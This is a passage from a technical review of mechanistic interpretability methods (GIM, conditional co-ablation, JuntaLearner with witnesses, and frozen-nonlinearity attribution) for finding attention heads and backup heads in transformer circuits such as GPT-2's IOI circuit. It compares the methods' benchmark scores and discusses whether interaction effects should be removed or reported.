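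A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so GIM's score of 2.13 means that its circuits often outperform the full model, presumably by leaving out components that hurt performance on the task. This is useful, but it isn't the same as reproducing what the model does. On CMD, a second MIB score that measures distance from the full model's performance, GIM did only about as well as EAP with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM mainly improves the signs of the attribution scores, which don't affect CMD.

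They measured the contribution of each change on a different problem, ranking the input tokens that matter for a classification, because this takes less compute. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction suffers when they remove the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency is how much it suffers when they keep only those tokens. Averaging their published scores over five models and six datasets gives:

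| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halved gradients | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Most of the benefit comes from the two changes that Edin and colleagues took from earlier work. The softmax temperature, their own addition, makes little difference on average. It could matter more for finding circuits, where the scores of individual heads and edges depend more directly on queries and keys, but Edin and colleagues did not test this separately.

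### Removing a known set and measuring again

Gong and colleagues ask which components become important once a known set has gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), takes a set $\mathcal{S}$ from the researcher and gives every other component $u$ the score

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S}\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}).$$

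Here $z$ is the vector of all logits, and the subscript lists the ablated components. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change. The score can be computed without a correct answer, and it takes two runs shared by all candidates plus two more for each candidate. With the three name movers as $\mathcal{S}$, GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads, for a total of 284 runs per prompt.

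Scores computed from the intact model can't always be used to identify backup heads. Suppose a main head writes $p = 2$, a backup writes $\max(0, 1 - p)$, and an irrelevant head always writes 0. In the intact model, the backup and the irrelevant head both write 0, so ablating either one changes nothing. If they write in the same direction, the output also has the same gradient with respect to each. Any score based on activations, gradients and ablation effects must then rank them equally. But once the main head is removed, the backup writes 1 while the irrelevant head still writes 0. Gong and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every score of this kind.

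Real backup heads rarely have this little effect in the intact model, so scores measured there can identify them to some extent. The table shows how well each method separated the eight documented IOI backups from the other heads, again measured by AUC (0.5 is chance).

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
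| AtP\* with a correction for cancelling gradients | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Gradient | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| CoAx | Both, compared | 0.941 |

Scores measured only after the removal do worse than CoAx because they also rank highly the heads that were already important before it. Comparing the model before and after the removal seems to matter more than the exact measure. A version of AtP\* that makes this comparison scored 0.938, and replacing the weighted variance with an ordinary squared distance still gave 0.905.

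Gong and colleagues also checked that removing other, equally damaging sets of heads wouldn't give the same result. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40. As described earlier, the result also held when they froze the normalization.

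The eight heads that CoAx ranks highest account for some of the repair. When the researchers removed the name movers and held these eight at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. They also measured incompleteness, the difference between how the circuit and the full model respond when the name movers are removed. Adding the eight heads to the main circuit lowered incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly lower than the documented circuit's 0.30. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after removal lowered it further, to 0.18. But ablating those heads was much less like ablating the documented backups, so low incompleteness doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right heads.

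Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between CoAx scores and directly measured repair averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 tests. In eight other models, circuits completed with CoAx beat randomly completed circuits in all eight, but beat circuits completed with the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

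CoAx also needs a good initial set. Noising might not supply one, since in the IOI circuit it ranks one of the three name movers 142nd, while denoising ranks all three at the top. CoAx also compares only the sizes of effects, ignoring whether they help or harm the answer. It could therefore show little growth for a head that goes from harming the answer to helping it by a similar amount, as L11H2 roughly does.

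### Searching over sets of heads

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use an idea from the philosophy of causation to try to find important heads without knowing a main set in advance. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

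The facts held fixed are called witnesses. In a transformer, a witness is a component downstream of the patched set that researchers pin to its value in the starting run, so it can't compensate. With patched set $\mathbf{M}$ and witnesses $\mathbf{W}$, the effect under noising becomes

$$Y(a) - Y(a, \mathbf{M}(a'), \mathbf{W}(a)).$$

The first term is the ordinary clean output. In the second, the patched components have corrupted values and the witnesses don't respond.

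On the IOI task, noising the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, while noising the backups had an effect of 0.74. With witnesses pinned, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60, which reversed the ranking. Both pairs of numbers are valid, but the first describes the effect of removing the heads when the rest of the model can respond, while the second comes closer to showing which heads produce the answer in the intact model.

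Since researchers rarely know which components to pin, the paper defines the witness-integrated set effect (WISE), an average over many random choices of patched sets and witnesses. Estimating it for every head by random sampling would take too many runs in a large model. JuntaLearner instead learns which sets to try:

1. It gives each head an adjustable inclusion score, initially 0.
2. At each step, it adds random noise to the scores, selects the $k$ highest heads, and patches them together. It can also pin a chosen fraction of the heads downstream.
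3. It uses the gradient of the measured effect to raise the scores of heads that make the effect larger.
4. It lowers $k$ as training proceeds. In GPT-2 small, $k$ goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.
5. It ranks the heads by their gradients, accumulated over all steps with limits on extreme values.

Large sets of heads can include both a main head and its backup, so the interaction between them affects the score even when nothing is held fixed. Smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be selected with them.

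The researchers tested the rankings on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the removal effect, which is the performance lost from patching the top-ranked heads as a share of the performance lost from patching all heads. They also subtracted the average damage to other tasks to measure how specific the removal is. The scores below are averages over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits.

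| Ranking | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Removal minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than noising each head separately. Its lead is larger in the top row, but that row uses the best of 24 to 76 settings for each task and measure, so the lead partly reflects the extra search. These results suggest that ordinary noising already works quite well for choosing a short list of heads to remove, because it includes each head's interaction with its clean bypass. They don't show that interactions are unimportant.

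Witnesses contributed nothing to the second row because none of its three settings pins any heads. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it made removal more specific to the task but lowered the other two scores. The scores probably fell because the tests themselves pin no heads. Pinning raises the rank of the name movers, but removing them does little damage when their backups can respond. Training on sets clearly helped, since starting with large sets and shrinking them beat training on single heads in all three models.

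JuntaLearner's other advantage is speed in large models, because its number of runs doesn't depend on the number of heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head. In the two smaller models, though, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than exact noising.

### Freezing the nonlinearities

Another option is to remove the interactions from the calculation, as attribution graphs do for attention patterns and normalization. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) apply one rule to both attention heads and MLP layers, and need no substitute for the MLP. They describe a head as selecting among positions and an MLP layer as selecting among neurons, with each adding up the selected values. They hold these selections and the normalization divisors at their values from a single run. Every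 attention score and every neuron's input is then a sum with one term per earlier component, so they can divide the credit for an output among those components and repeat this back to the input tokens. The procedure, UNPACK, needs one forward pass and no gradients or patching.

They also score how strongly each component affects later attention scores or MLP inputs. These scores, which the paper calls "interaction scores", measure the strength of connections, not INT. To test them, the researchers subtracted a component's output from the inputs to all later attention layers, or all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the scores and this decline in prediction was between 0.72 and 0.96 in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

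This is strong agreement for a method that needs so little compute, but the test was fairly easy. It used five components per layer, chosen to cover the full range of scores, and their order is easier to predict than that of components with similar scores. The test also removed only one component at a time, so it can't show whether the scores predict joint effects.

The frozen graph can also recover known connections. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries on every prompt, and ranked first. But first-layer components also received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the task was present. The researchers could recognise these components only by comparing the IOI prompts with matched prompts in which no name repeats. On the matched prompts, the credited heads that belong to the circuit appeared much less often, while the first-layer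 components hardly changed. So the method doesn't need corrupted prompts to build the graph, but may need them to interpret it.

A frozen graph describes how the output arose in one run, but not how it would change if an input were removed. For example, suppose two inputs of equal size feed an AND gate, an OR gate, or a plain sum. The frozen graph divides the output in proportion to what each input wrote, so each gets half in all three cases. But removing one input eliminates the AND gate's output, leaves the OR gate's output unchanged, and halves the sum. The frozen graph also can't show self-repair, in which later components respond to a removal.

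UNPACK also divides shared credit by convention, giving a third each to a head's key, query and value, even though removing any one of them could remove the whole effect. Chen, Plaat and van Stein accept that their scores measure contribution, not causal effect, and recommend using them alongside interventions.

### Should researchers remove interaction or report it?

Researchers who want to describe each component separately have a reason to remove interaction, because it makes a component's score depend on the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* accepts this but argues that no method that uses little compute can do it reliably. Subtracting INT leaves the PIE, which is close to zero for the early IOI heads that the circuit needs. A method guaranteed to control for every interaction would have to search over combinations of components, which is infeasible in current models.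 The paper therefore recommends treating INT as a finding, as epidemiologists do when a treatment works differently in different groups. A large INT is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt, and interactions between groups of components can show where two mechanisms overlap.

The other methods mostly do neither. Edin and colleagues and *Slaying the Hydra* fold interactions into one number per component, as any ranking must. Edin and colleagues say that the causal question determines whether this number should measure joint or separate effects. Disabling a behaviour requires joint effects, because the backups will respond, but someone who wants to know which heads produced an answer may prefer to hold the backups fixed. A single ranking can't serve both purposes when joint and separate effects put the heads in different orders, as they do for the name movers and their backups.

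Gong and colleagues come closer to reporting the interaction by measuring how much a component's effect changes when a specified set of other components is removed. This is more informative than one INT per head because it shows what the component interacts with, but the researcher has to choose the set first. They also argue that an explanation of a self-repairing model should include how the model reorganizes after damage.

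*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also notes that INT can be hard to interpret. In the IOI circuit, it is easy to interpret because heads with the same role usually have the same sign, and earlier researchers had worked out the roles independently. If a model spreads a function over many components that each do several things, INT will mix positive and negative relationships, so a value near zero could come from strong interactions that cancel.
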